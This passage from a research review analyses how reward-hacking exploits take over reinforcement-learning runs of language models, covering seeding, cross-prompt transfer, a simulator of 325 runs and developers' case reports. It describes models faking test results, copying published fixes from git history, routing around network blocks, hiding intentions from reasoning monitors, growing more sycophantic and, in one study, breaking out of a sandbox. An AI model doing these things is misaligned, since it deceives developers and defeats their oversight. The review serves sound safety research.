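For the document setting, the researchers fine-tuned each model on about 70,000 synthetic articles, papers and blog posts, with no ordinary text mixed in, and then did a short stage of instruction tuning. Before reinforcement learning, the fine-tuned models mentioned one of the three specific hacks in 25 to 30 percent of their answers to general questions about reward hacking, compared with 0 to 7 percent for the original models. But at that stage the fine-tuned models hacked very rarely on coding tasks with no hints, and the original models never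 did.

That slight tendency was enough for both Olmo models to learn to hack in both of their runs, but GPT-OSS-20b and GPT-OSS-120b did not learn to in any of their four. This is the clearest evidence here against the claim that any nonzero starting rate is enough. However, the post doesn't give the exact starting rates, and the GPT-OSS rates may have been lower than the Olmo ones.

The models' earlier training may explain the difference. The Olmo models came from checkpoints saved before post-training, while the GPT-OSS models were the finished versions OpenAI released. Lack of ability can't be the explanation, because GPT-OSS-120b found exploits without any seeding in the more varied environments described earlier. The GPT-OSS models in the replication also learned to hack when they got both the documents and the hints in the prompt, a combination the researchers ran by accident. In tests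 before reinforcement learning, the fine-tuned GPT-OSS models hacked more than their original versions when the prompt described the hacks, so the prompt probably raised a starting rate that the documents alone had left too low.

In one run in the prompted setting, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo learned to hack and then lost the behavior. In several long runs, the reward collapsed to near zero, and the model later learned to hack again, more robustly than before. The researchers have no explanation for this.

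The comparison runs had the loopholes closed, so they show what training does when there are no hacks to find, but not whether an Olmo model would have found the open loopholes by itself.

### What seeding changes

These methods all make a takeover more likely, but they don't change the same things.

| Method | Effect on the starting rate | Effect on the form of the exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks in the fine-tuning data (Countdown-Code) | Still nearly zero, but high enough for several models to take off | Probably moves the model toward the exploit in the data |
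| Documents describing the hacks (open replication) | From never to very rare | Teaches the names and methods of three specific hacks |
| Hints in the prompt (open replication) | Clearly higher for GPT-OSS with documents, and little different for Olmo | Points to the same three hacks |
| A prompt to look for exploits (EleutherAI) | Not reported, but training then amplified hacking | Leaves the model to work out the exploit from the problem |

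Documents can also change how a model views hacking. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on about 56,000 documents that present reward hacking as helpful because it shows developers where their environments are vulnerable. The documents were meant to make hacking seem compatible with good behavior, but they could plausibly also raise the rate at which the model hacks at the start of RL.

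When a seeded exploit takes over a run, that is good evidence about growth from the seeded rate, but little evidence about whether the model would have found the exploit without seeding. The starting rate also depends on the model's earlier training data, including other models' outputs. The hacks in Countdown-Code came from ordinary training data that had passed an ordinary filter, so a developer who distills a stronger model could seed an exploit without knowing it.

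### Failed runs rarely get published

Published experiments probably overstate how often a rare exploit takes over. EleutherAI reported its failure in a blog post about a change of plan. The post included a chart from one run but no table of the settings it had tried. Golechha and colleagues got consistent hacking only after improving their training code and changing the training data. One outside user of Wong and colleagues' code reported that the hacking appeared as described, and another reported almost none.

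Many more failures may be unpublished. According to one researcher, several groups tried and failed to produce broader misalignment by teaching models to hack through reinforcement learning, and never published their results. Those groups were studying the effects of hacking, but a group whose model never found the exploit would have had even less to publish.

A run of 51,200 rollouts with a 1-in-10,000 exploit has 5.1 expected successes, which gives it a 4 percent chance of take-off under the Deusto law. If ten groups each tried one such run, there would be about a 1 in 3 chance that at least one would take off. If only the groups whose runs took off published, readers would correctly conclude that such an exploit can take over in 51,200 rollouts, but they might also wrongly conclude that it usually does.

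## Transfer between prompts and the prediction of takeover

Most of the estimates so far add up a run's successes across all prompts. That is right only if a success on one prompt also makes the behavior more likely on other prompts, which is called transfer. The example run has about five exploits in 51,200 rollouts. If it trains on 1,000 prompts, nearly all of them never produce an exploit, so without transfer the exploit can't spread to them.

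### Transfer as a multiplier

Suppose a run trains on $M$ prompts, and a success on one of them raises the exploit's log-odds there by a fixed amount. Suppose it also raises the log-odds on every other prompt by a fraction $k$ of that amount. If the run contains $S$ successes spread evenly, each prompt gets the benefit of

$$\frac{S}{M}\,\big[1+k(M-1)\big]$$

successes. The table works this out for 1,000 prompts and a starting rate of 1 in 10,000.

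| Transfer, $k$ | Effective successes per prompt in the example run | Rollouts needed for one effective success per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.005 | 10 million |
| 0.01 | 0.056 | 910,000 |
| 0.5 | 2.6 | 20,000 |
| 1 | 5.1 | 10,000 |

Going from no transfer to half transfer makes each success count 500 times as much, while going from half to full transfer only doubles its effect. Even a $k$ of 0.01 makes each success count 11 times as much as it would with no transfer. The puzzle game, in which most models learned all nine rules or none, suggests that $k$ can be this small in practice. The chance of a winning switch in that game grew about half as much, on a logarithmic scale, on problems the run had not shown as on repeated ones. But an unseen problem receives transfer from every success in the run, so a $k$ of a few percent would have been enough to produce this growth if a few dozen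 problems rewarded the switch.

Transfer matters most when the exploit is easy to find on only a few prompts. In an earlier example, the model found the exploit once in 100 attempts on 10 of 1,000 prompts. With $k=0$, it could learn the exploit only on those ten prompts. With $k=0.5$, the five successes on those prompts count as 2.6 effective successes on each of the other 990. If the exploit doesn't work on some of the 990, the model will try it there, fail, and become less likely to use it again.

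Transfer can also put a rare exploit ahead of a more common honest solution. Each prompt gets about 51 rollouts in the example run. If honest solutions don't transfer at all, a prompt that the model solves honestly half the time yields about 26 honest successes and 2.6 effective exploits. A prompt that it solves honestly 1 percent of the time yields 0.5 honest successes, so the exploit is ahead by a factor of five.

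### A simulator of 325 runs

*SimHack*, from Google Research and the University of Illinois, replaces the single number $k$ with values learned from real runs. The study included 325 GRPO runs on LeetCode problems, using Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. The runs covered 33 recipes, which differed in model size, prompt order, rollouts per prompt, learning rate and KL penalty. In total, they used more than 19.3 million rollouts and about 9,000 GPU-hours.

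Most of the runs (305) used the `run_tests()` loophole from Wong and colleagues' experiments. In the other 20, the grader accepted any program that passed the examples printed in the prompt, so a model could write those answers into its code. The researchers counted a rollout as a hack if it replaced the tests with weaker ones, even when its solution was correct. Wong and colleagues counted such rollouts as correct, so the two studies' takeover steps aren't directly comparable.

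The simulator ignores the model's parameters. For each prompt, it stores the probabilities of three outcomes: a correct solution, a hack and anything else. It then imitates a training run:

1. It picks the prompts that the recipe schedules for the step.
2. It draws rollouts for each prompt at random from the stored probabilities.
3. It updates the probabilities for every prompt, including those it didn't pick.
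4. It repeats this to the end of the run, and then simulates the whole run again to get a range of takeover steps.

Let $\Delta_t$ be the change since the start of training in the log-odds of a correct solution and of a hack, relative to the third outcome, on every prompt. Leaving out a smoothing term, the update is

$$\Delta_{t+1} = (1+\eta_t A_t)\odot\Delta_t+\eta_t b_t$$

where $\eta_t$ follows the learning rate and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The multiplicative term $A_t$ speeds up or slows down changes that have already begun. The additive term $b_t$ brings in new changes. Since $\Delta$ starts at zero, the first movement on any prompt has to come from $b_t$.

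For prompt $i$ and one of the two behaviors, the additive term is

$$b_t[i]=\frac{1}{|\mathcal I_t|}\sum_r\frac{a_r}{n_r}\,\langle V[i],\,U[r]\rangle$$

The sum runs over the step's correct and hacking rollouts, $|\mathcal I_t|$ is the number of prompts in the step, $a_r$ is the rollout's advantage divided by its group's standard deviation, and $n_r$ is the number of rollouts that its prompt contributed. $U[r]$ is a short list of numbers for the rollout's prompt and behavior, and $V[i]$ is another for the prompt that receives the effect. Their product $\langle V[i],U[r]\rangle$ plays the role of $k$, but it has a separate value for each pair of prompts and can be negative. The researchers use short lists because a full table of these values for 992 problems and two behaviors would have almost 4 million entries. They fit all the numbers to the outcomes recorded at each step of the reference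 runs.

### What brings takeover forward

A model's hack rate before training did not by itself determine when takeover happened, and models with higher rates sometimes took much longer than models with lower ones. In Prime Intellect's keyword runs, more common words generally took over sooner, but those runs compared words within a single model. Different starting models can also differ in other ways that matter, such as how many problems they solve honestly. Runs from the same starting model reached takeover at quite different steps when the recipe changed, and even repeated runs of one recipe varied.

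Takeover came earlier with more rollouts per prompt. The recipes varied this number from 16 to 64 and usually used 16 prompts per step, so the largest setting drew 1,024 rollouts per step and the smallest drew 256. A run with 64 rollouts per prompt would need fewer rollouts overall than a run with 16 only if it reached takeover in less than a quarter of the steps, so the result doesn't show that larger groups use rollouts more efficiently.

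Easy-first ordering, a common choice in reinforcement learning, also led to earlier takeover than many other orders. The researchers suggest that this order concentrates hard prompts late in training, where honest solutions are too rare to compete with hacks the model has already found. Part of the effect may come from how they measure takeover. With 992 problems and 16 per step, one pass through the data takes 62 steps, and an easy-first pass ends with batches of only hard problems. Hacks could make up half of such a batch while the model was still solving most easy problems honestly.

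### How accurate the forecasts are

For the main test, the researchers fitted the simulator to ten runs of the 0.6-billion-parameter model with a single recipe. They then forecast the median takeover step for eight recipes with the 4-billion-parameter model. For comparison, they took ten real runs of each recipe and used five to predict the other five.

| Recipe | Error of the simulator | Error of five real runs |
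|---|---|---|
| Lower learning rate | 0% | 0% |
| Random order, first seed | 13.3% | 16.9% |
| Random order, second seed | 13.8% | 27.9% |
| Hack-prone prompts first | 7.9% | 27.4% |
| Hack-prone prompts last | 18.1% | 44.5% |
| Easy prompts first | 9.5% | 8.8% |
| 32 rollouts per prompt | 19.3% | 40.3% |
| 64 rollouts per prompt | 8.5% | 22.3% |
| Average | 11.3% | 23.5% |

The simulator's median forecasts were about twice as accurate as those from five real runs of the same recipe, which shows how much luck affects the timing of a takeover. The simulator also ranked the recipes better, with a rank correlation of 0.85 between predicted and actual takeover steps, compared with 0.67 for the real runs. The two methods were about equally accurate at predicting the step by which a fifth of runs had reached takeover, which matters more to a cautious developer. The ten reference runs used about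 133 GPU-hours, less than three runs of the larger model.

The zero errors in the first row were probably easy to achieve. The researchers assign the last step to any run that never reaches takeover, so zero error suggests that none of the runs with the lower learning rate reached it. Without that recipe, the simulator's average error is 12.9 percent. The row also suggests that cutting the learning rate from 0.00007 to 0.00003 kept hacks below half of the rollouts for the whole run. This is consistent with the puzzle game, where a lower learning rate raised the number of successes needed.

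The simulator requires the starting probability of a hack on every prompt, which the researchers estimated from 1,024 responses per prompt, or about a million in all. If an exploit had a 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing in each response, about 90 percent of the prompts would show no hacks in that sample. The simulator replaces a measured rate of zero with a small positive number, so its forecast would depend partly on the number chosen. The simulator also stores values for particular prompts, so it can't forecast a run on new problems. If no reference run sampled the exploit, the fit would contain no information about how it spreads.

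### Prompt order and the prompts that spread hacking

The researchers also used the simulator to choose prompt orders that would delay takeover. They designed candidates by hand, trained real models with the four that looked most promising in simulation, and compared the results with those from four simpler orders: random, easy prompts first, hack-prone prompts first and hack-prone prompts last. In the real runs, takeover came 96.6 percent later on average with the four chosen orders, and the share of correct, honest solutions before takeover was 4.7 percent higher in relative terms.

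This result shows that prompt order can nearly double the time before takeover when the problems and the loophole stay the same. It is weaker evidence that the simulator helped, because the researchers tested only the hand-made orders that the simulator ranked highly, and the ones it ranked lower might have worked too. The correlation of 0.79 between simulated and real takeover steps across all eight orders is better evidence that it helped.

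The additive term also gives each prompt a score for how strongly hacks on it raise hacking elsewhere. These were the three highest-scoring problems, with an example of a hack on each:

- Problem 1931 asks for the number of ways to color a grid. The hack returned memorized answers for three grid sizes and 0 for all others.
- Problem 650 asks for a minimum number of steps. The hack returned the input number itself, except when the input was 1.
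- Problem 555 asks for the best way to join strings in a loop. The hack reversed each string and joined them in reverse order.

A developer could inspect or remove such prompts before training. But the scores come from a fitted model, and other combinations of scores might fit the same runs almost as well. Training without the three prompts would be a better test of whether they cause hacking to spread.

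### Physics problems that did not help each other

Yang's physics experiments showed much less transfer than the coding runs. Repeated training on a few hard problems raised the solve rate on those problems but not on others. Sample size is unlikely to explain the difference, because Yang's main run had 92,160 rollouts and a 400-step coding run with 256 rollouts per step has 102,400.

Yang looked for transfer between closely related problems by pairing each of 160 hard training problems with an easier twin that needed the same physics and method but described a different situation. He then compared the twins of the 75 problems that had earned reward in the second half of the main run with the twins of the other 85. The table shows the share of single attempts that succeeded.

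| Problems | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Training problems that earned reward | 2% | 21% |
| Their twins | 28% | 55% |
| Other training problems | 1% | 2% |
| Their twins | 36% | 54% |

Both sets of twins improved, by 27 and 18 points. Most of the improvement came from the model answering more often before it reached the limit of about 12,000 tokens. It finished 37 to 45 percent of its attempts on the twins before training and 76 to 78 percent afterward. Among finished attempts, the share with correct answers fell slightly. The model had learned to finish in time on all kinds of problems, including the twins of problems that had earned no reward.

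The remaining 9-point difference between the two sets of twins could be transfer of physics content. On Yang's main measure, the average score, the difference was 9.6 points, with a 95 percent interval from 0.8 to 18.2. Finishing accounts for 26 to 62 percent of the gap in success rates, depending on the random seed and on how one divides the credit. After an adjustment for differences between the two groups before training, the score difference fell to 7.7 points, with an interval from −0.4 to 16.0. The difference on the training problems themselves was 18.6 points. Dividing 7.7 by 18.6 gives a crude $k$ of 0.4 between a problem and its closest relative, but anything from zero to almost 0.9 would fit the data. Yang concludes that the experiment neither shows nor excludes transfer of content.

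In another run, he gave stronger help by replacing some failed rollouts with correct solutions that a teacher model had written with a hint. The model went from fully solving 12 percent of the problems taught this way to 59 percent. Its results on 371 untouched problems fell by about 5 points, and it did no better on those similar to the taught problems than on the rest.

### Shared tricks and problem-specific solutions

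Yang's explanation for why finishing transfers and physics content doesn't also helps to reconcile his results with the coding runs. A rollout on a physics problem earns its reward only if it finishes and the answer is right. Write $f$ for whether it finishes and $c$ for whether a finished answer is correct, so that the reward is $r=fc$. The average policy-gradient update is the covariance between the reward and the gradient of the log-probability, which splits as

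$$\mathrm{Cov}(r,\nabla\log\pi)=\underbrace{\mathrm{Cov}\big(f\,\mathbb E[c\mid f],\,\nabla\log\pi\big)}_{\text{finishing}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E\big[f\,\mathrm{Cov}(c,\nabla\log\pi\mid f)\big]}_{\text{content}}$$

Finishing in time takes much the same change in behavior on every problem, so the finishing parts of the updates from all 96 problems in a step point in similar directions and add up. The content parts add up only when the same problem comes back, since the right setup for a pulley doesn't help with a lens. Finishing explained 48 percent of the differences in reward within a group early in training, and 21 percent by the time most rollouts finished.

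A hack that replaces `run_tests()` resembles finishing because the same few lines earn the reward on any problem. Every success therefore pushes the model in nearly the same direction, and $k$ could be close to 1. An honest solution to one LeetCode problem is more like physics content, with a $k$ closer to zero. The same would be true of an exploit that had to be different for each task, even if it were as common at the start as the `run_tests()` hack.

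The 20 runs with visible examples offer some support for this. At first, the most common way to pass only the examples was to write an ordinary program with a mistake that the examples didn't expose. Programs that hard-coded the printed answers were much rarer, but they eventually dominated. Both earned the same reward, so without transfer the more common kind should have grown faster. Hard-coding works on any problem, whereas a mistake that happens to pass the examples is specific to one problem. With 1,000 prompts, a behavior with a starting rate of 0.1 percent and a $k$ of 0.5 gets about five times the initial push of one with a starting rate of 10 percent and no transfer. *SimHack* does not offer this explanation, and it may not be the only one, since some of the programs with mistakes could have turned into correct solutions.

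Transfer may also depend on the model. EleutherAI suspected that Qwen 3 models transfer hacking to new problems less readily than GPT-OSS models. Neither study ran a cleaner test of the shared-trick explanation, which would be to train one model on two loopholes with the same starting rate, one where a single trick works on every prompt and one where each prompt needs a different trick. Yang chose problems that the model almost never solved, and he notes that successes might still spread to problems it sometimes solves.

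### Training on one example

Earlier experiments show that reinforcing a habit on a single problem can improve answers to many other problems that share it. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 128 copies of one problem per step, with eight responses to each copy. With the best single problem, accuracy on MATH500, a benchmark of 500 mathematics problems, rose from 36.0 to 73.6 percent. Training on 1,209 problems gave the same result.

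Training on one geometry problem raised the model's accuracy in other subjects too, from 37.1 to 89.5 percent in algebra, from 24.2 to 83.9 percent in number theory, and from 48.0 to 55.8 percent on a set of elementary science questions. The model learned to solve the training problem almost every time within 100 steps, but its test scores kept improving for more than 1,000 steps after that.

One of the best training problems was about wind pressure on a sail. In 128 attempts, the untrained model gave the dataset's answer, 12.8, 6.3 percent of the time and the more precise 12.7 57.8 percent of the time. So the rewarded answer was about 600 times as common at the start as a 1-in-10,000 exploit, and each step would have contained about 65 successes. Two other problems, one with a wrong label and one that was too hard, almost never produced a rewarded answer. They raised accuracy by only 18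 and 9 points, while most others raised it by about 30.

It is surprising that they raised it at all. The researchers repeated the sail experiment with different labels to see what the reward contributed. All the runs in the table used the same entropy bonus.

| Rewarded answer | Did the model learn to give it? | MATH500 accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| 12.8 (the dataset's answer) | Yes | 74.8% |
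| 12.7 (more precise) | Yes | 73.4% |
| 4 (wrong) | Yes | 57.0% |
| 929725 (wrong) | No | 64.4% |
| None, entropy bonus only | – | 63.4% |

Rewarding an answer the model never learned to give had almost the same effect as giving no reward, as expected if that answer never appeared in a rollout. Rewarding a wrong answer that the model could produce gave worse results than no reward, presumably because training reinforced the faulty reasoning behind it. But every version beat the untrained model by at least 21 points. Wang and colleagues attribute a large part of the gain from some examples, and from training on the full set, to the model learning to present its answers in the required format. This habit, like finishing in time, applies to every problem.

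The effect was much smaller in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which had already been instruction-tuned. Training on the sail problem raised its accuracy from 40.8 to 45.8 percent, and training on all 1,209 problems raised it to 43.2 percent. Differences of a few points mean little, because each reported score is the best from any checkpoint, which tends to raise the scores of longer runs. A later paper, *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026), reports that training on one well-chosen mathematics problem improved reasoning in physics, chemistry and biology, and that a synthetic problem combining several subjects worked better than any natural one.

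These experiments show that $k$ can be large for general habits, but not that a few successes are enough, because even the sail problem yielded thousands of rewarded answers within the first 100 steps.

### Hacks that carry over to other tasks

Once a model hacks often on one task, it tends to do so on others. Khalifa and colleagues tested models that had learned to cheat at their arithmetic game on programming problems. The models also cheated on HumanEval, a set of short exercises, and cheated less often on the harder LeetCode problems. The researchers think the difficulty made cheating harder to carry out.

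*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) trained a model to find exploits in one area and then tested it in others. Training it to game coding tests raised its rate of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, from 36.2 to 58.7 percent, even though nothing rewarded sycophancy. Training on sycophancy raised the rate of gaming coding tests from 4.2 to 28.3 percent.

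That second change multiplies the odds of a coding hack by nine. If the same multiplier applied to an exploit with a starting rate of 1 in 10,000, the rate would rise to about 1 in 1,100. The example run would then contain about 46 exploits instead of five, and the chance of take-off, under the law fitted to the puzzle game, would be 64 percent instead of 4 percent. A common exploit could therefore seed a rarer one. However, the multiplier may be quite different for a behavior 400 times rarer than the one measured. It also reflects a full course of training on the other exploit, so it would help only in a run where that exploit had already spread.

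## Takeovers reported from developers' own training runs

In the controlled experiments, researchers chose the loophole, the model or the reward. Developers training models for release usually try to keep loopholes out, and some train on far more rollouts. Their reports describe the exploits and habits that spread anyway, but seldom include how rare those behaviors were at the start.

OpenAI published some of the earliest examples in March 2025, in a paper by Baker and colleagues. Rogero (2026) reproduces excerpts from it in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The excerpts show plans that OpenAI's models made during training to cheat on programming tasks. One plan was to make a verification function always return true. Another was to report success whenever the input was empty, without running the simulation, because the tests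 checked only a return value. Rogero doesn't report how often these exploits occurred or how fast they spread. He does report that making the reward depend on a monitor that reads a model's reasoning can teach the model to hide its intentions and keep hacking. Wong and colleagues saw a similar shift toward hacks that their judge tended to miss.

### Copying the published fix

The exploit developers report most often comes from coding tasks built from real bug fixes. The model gets an open-source project as it stood just before someone fixed a bug, and it has to write a fix that passes the tests. But the real fix is public and may even be inside the environment, because git, the tool that records a project's history, can also keep later versions of the code. A model that finds the fix can pass the tests on a problem it could not solve. The same few commands work on thousands of tasks, so a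 success on one should transfer well to others, as it did with the `run_tests()` hack.

The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes such a case in the training of an 80-billion-parameter coding model. Before training, the team had removed the projects' links to GitHub, along with branches and tags that might expose later code. In the later stages of reinforcement learning, the model began reconnecting projects to GitHub or downloading their history. The team could not cut off the network because the model needed it to install software, so they blocked any command that combined a link to the project's repository with a network tool. After reading rollouts by hand, the team concluded that the blocker had effectively eliminated the hacking.

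The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes the exploit in Xiaomi's reinforcement-learning experiment on Qwen3-32B, which used environments Xiaomi had not cleaned. Xiaomi tracked the exploit by counting commands such as `git log --all`, which lists later versions along with earlier ones. The count includes attempts that found nothing, so it overstates the number of rewarded exploits. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes models that copied code from git history, leftover build files and duplicate source folders. The developers deleted all of these. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes how the Qwen Team later logged every command, network access and git operation in each rollout to catch such shortcuts.

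These accounts don't include starting rates, which may not have been very low. Before reinforcement learning, the Qwen Team trained its model on solutions that an older model had written for similar tasks, after discarding those that failed. A copied fix passes the tests, so it would have survived this filter. In Countdown-Code, hacks that had survived a similar filter led to a takeover in some models. I don't know of any count of copied fixes in Qwen's data, so this is only a possibility.

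### Poolside's weekend

Staff at Poolside, a company that develops coding models, found that a reinforcement-learning run for the Laguna M.1 model had gained 20 percent over a weekend on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of real software repairs. The new score, about 64 percent, would have put the model at the top of the leaderboard, ahead of much larger models. Staff became suspicious because other benchmarks showed no similar jump. Adams, Patankar and Martin (2026), in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, trace the gain to git history that still contained the fixes.

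After the project's history was removed, the model searched GitHub for the fix instead. When Poolside blocked GitHub, the model tried package registries, web archives and other hosting sites, not always successfully. Poolside also added a sentence to the prompt telling the model not to use online solutions or copy from the project's history. In early tests on this checkpoint, hacking fell measurably but did not stop. The company is now building judges to detect the hacks it knows about.

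The jump is weaker evidence about rare exploits than it looks. SWE-Bench Pro is a test, and Adams and colleagues don't say whether the training tasks had the same flaw. If those tasks did, training probably reinforced the exploit directly; otherwise, the model may have become better at using git in general and then found the fixes on the benchmark. Adams and colleagues also don't report the same checkpoint's score with the history removed, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from cheating.

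The speed of the jump is also weak evidence of the starting rate. An exploit can stay rare for nearly all the time before it takes over, as it does under the two-action growth law, so a developer who checks the score on Friday and again on Monday could easily see only the end of its growth.

### Audits of 147 environments

General Reasoning, a company that trains groups of agents to work together, trained a 120-billion-parameter model in 147 environments and audited them throughout the run (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026, *Avalon-M1*). Every one to three days, the team checked between 10,000 and 100,000 attempts for signs of cheating, such as commands that read the grader's files or many attempts with exactly the same score. They made 305 fixes over the run.

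The audits show how quickly one exploit can replace another. After Zarov and colleagues removed later versions from the git history of a set of software-repair tasks called OpenSWE, one audit found that 24 of 66 attempts had instead downloaded the project or the fix from GitHub. Those attempts earned an average reward of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the rest. In a group with the same mix, a download would have an advantage of about +0.34 before any division, and every other attempt about −0.19. (The gap may be smaller on any single task, since the model may have downloaded fixes mainly where they were easy to find.)

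The second exploit, downloading the published fix, grew to 36 percent within a few days, but it may already have been fairly common when the first route closed, because the earlier hack had probably taught the model to look for that fix. As in Beigi and colleagues' runs with some loopholes closed, the second exploit started in a model that had already learned to hack, and its rate in an untrained model could be far lower.

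Some of the other exploits were so simple that they were probably never rare. In one environment, the task was to write an interpreter for WebAssembly, a low-level code format. Printing "error" for every input earned 75 percent of the best honest program's score, and 53 of 225 attempts ended with exactly that score. This exploit resembles the mediocre action in the bandit problems.

Other exploits took a lot of work. In an environment that asked for a C compiler, one agent ran an existing compiler on the public test programs and stored the outputs in a table. The graders changed the names and spacing in the programs to catch this trick, but the agent had stripped those details before building its table. The table matched all 518 altered programs and scored 1,247, while the best honest score was 289. Zarov and colleagues then changed the programs more deeply, and the table missed 98.6 percent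 of them. An exploit like this might well start at a rate below 1 in 10,000. But they describe only one agent that used it, so the example shows that a run can sample an elaborate exploit, not that training amplified it.

### Anthropic's rollback and its 80 flawed environments

In the case with the clearest bound on speed, two habits developed within three days of training. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that Claude Mythos Preview, then in training, was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this to environments whose prompts did mention one. The model was also earning a reward meant for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic discarded the three days of training, resumed from a checkpoint that had not yet learned these habits, and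 changed the environments.

So the habits went from absent, or too rare to notice, to obvious in at most three days. Converting that time into a number of successes would require knowing how many rollouts it included. Rolling back also removes the behavior more thoroughly than closing a loophole does. In Beigi and colleagues' runs, hacking returned quickly once the loopholes reopened, but a model restored from an early checkpoint has to discover the exploit again.

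Anthropic says it did not detect Claude Sonnet 3.7's tendency to hack until late in training. By spring 2026, it was producing environments faster than it could check them, and in April it froze changes to them for about a month. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in its production mix for problems ranging from hackable rewards to broken tasks. In some cases, human reviewers had wrongly dismissed automated warnings, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

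To find out what would happen without these checks, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 production environments known to be hackable. The model learned to hack. In simulated security tests, it also broke out of its sandbox and attacked outside systems to steal an answer key. The checkpoint it started from never did this. Like Anthropic's seeded study from 2025, the experiment is much more informative about the consequences of hacking than about how rare a hack can be and still be amplified. Anthropic chose the 80 environments because models had hacked them in real runs or reviewers had found them hackable, and training on those alone gives the exploits far more weight than they would have in a normal mix.

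### Goblins

A rewarded behavior can spread without being an exploit. OpenAI's models developed a habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and similar creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 percent after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, and use of "gremlin" rose by 52 percent. This did not look alarming, and OpenAI found the cause only after a larger increase with GPT-5.4.

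The cause was a reward for a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. OpenAI compared outputs for the same task with and without the creature words, and the reward favored the outputs with those words in 76.2 percent of the datasets it checked. Nerdy responses made up only 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's output but contained 66.7 percent of its mentions of goblins. On average, a Nerdy response therefore contained about 78 times as many mentions as a non-Nerdy one.

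OpenAI applied the reward only to the Nerdy prompt, but the habit also spread to prompts without it. During training, mentions of the creatures grew by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt. When both rates are low, equal proportional growth means an equal rise in log-odds, so the transfer multiplier $k$ between the two kinds of prompt was close to 1.

The habit that one model learned through reinforcement learning also passed to the next through supervised training data. OpenAI included some of its models' outputs in this data, and it later found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the data for GPT-5.5. That model never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, so OpenAI also added an instruction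 against goblins to the prompt of its coding product, Codex.

OpenAI publishes relative increases but no absolute rates, so the word could have started at 1 in 1,000 responses or 1 in 100,000. It probably never appeared in close to half of all responses. A behavior can therefore grow severalfold and reach millions of users without taking over in the sense used for exploits.

### Exploits that stayed rare

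Two accounts describe exploits that did not take over. *Reward Hacking*, an outside summary of Anthropic's system card (safety documentation) for Mythos Preview, covers a review of several hundred thousand training transcripts. In about 0.05 percent of training episodes, the model tried to get around network restrictions and download data that would let it shortcut the task. It succeeded in about 0.01 percent of episodes.

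This is the closest match in a real run to the 1-in-10,000 exploit in the worked example. A sample of 300,000 transcripts would contain about 30 successes, close to the 35 successful groups that gave even odds of take-off in the puzzle game. But 0.01 percent is an average over the transcripts reviewed, and the rate at the start of the run may have been different. If the shortcut was possible in only 1 percent of episodes, its success rate in those episodes would have been 1 percent. The figures also don't show whether the successful episodes earned more reward than honest ones.

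*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the other account, gives the scale of Xiaomi's training, which used GRPO with 1,568 prompts per step and 16 rollouts per prompt, or about 25,000 rollouts per step. The example run's 51,200 rollouts would fill about two of these steps. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a single step would contain 2.5 exploits on average. The expected total would pass 35 after 14 steps, and would reach 580, the figure from Lyu and colleagues, after about 230. With this many rollouts, sampling a 1-in-10,000 exploit is no longer the main obstacle, at least if the exploit works on most prompts.

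Even so, the share of rollouts that Xiaomi confirmed as hacks stayed below 2 percent throughout the run for both sizes of model. Xiaomi had taken several precautions:

- It added training examples in which the model notices that it is about to take a shortcut and corrects itself, which is seeding in reverse.
- It had another agent search every environment for exploits, and repeated the cleanup until that agent found none.
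- During training, an automated grader set the reward of confirmed hacks to zero before computing advantages.

The last precaution resembles the penalty that worked better than screening in Wong and colleagues' experiments. At 2 percent, a step would still contain about 500 hacks, so the model probably had plenty of chances to learn them. But the figure excludes hacks that the grader missed, which are the ones training would reinforce.

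In separate runs without the online grader, Xiaomi saw other habits become more common, such as writing code that hides errors instead of handling them and checks that accept more than they should. These habits made programs more likely to pass the tests. They fall somewhere between exploits and bad style, and a monitor that detects only copied fixes would miss them.

### Comparing the cases

None of these accounts gives the rate of the behavior before training. The table shows what they do give, with a dash where information is missing.

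| Training run | What spread | When the developer noticed | How far it had spread | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models, 2025 | Faked verification and test results | During training | – | Monitors that read the reasoning |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | Downloading the published fix | Later stages of training | – | Blocked certain commands |
| Xiaomi's experiment on Qwen3-32B | Looking for later code in git history | During training | – | Cleaned the environments |
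| *Maco-RL* | Copying leftover code | Early training and testing | – | Deleted the leftover code |
| Laguna M.1 | Finding the published fix | After a weekend | Benchmark score up 20%, share of hacks unknown | Cleaned history, changed the prompt, built judges |
| Avalon-M1-Mini | Downloading fixes, constant answers | Audits every one to three days | 24 of 66 and 53 of 225 attempts | 305 fixes to environments and tools |
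| Claude Mythos Preview | Notes to a reviewer, extra disclaimers | Within three days of training | – | Rolled back and changed the environments |
| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5 | Mentions of goblins | After release | Up 175% after GPT-5.1 | Removed the reward, filtered the data |

The hacks in the Avalon run had reached 24 to 36 percent of attempts when the auditors counted them. Such counts tend to be high partly because of the size of the audits. A round of 10,000 to 100,000 attempts, spread evenly over 147 environments, covers 68 to 680 attempts in each. An exploit that occurs once in 10,000 attempts in one environment has only a 0.7 to 7 percent chance of appearing in a round, while one that occurs in 1 percent of attempts would appear in about half of the smaller rounds and nearly all of the larger ones. Auditors therefore tend to discover an exploit after the slow part of its growth is over,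 when the evidence about its starting rate is in old logs that nobody had a reason to search.

### Missing cases

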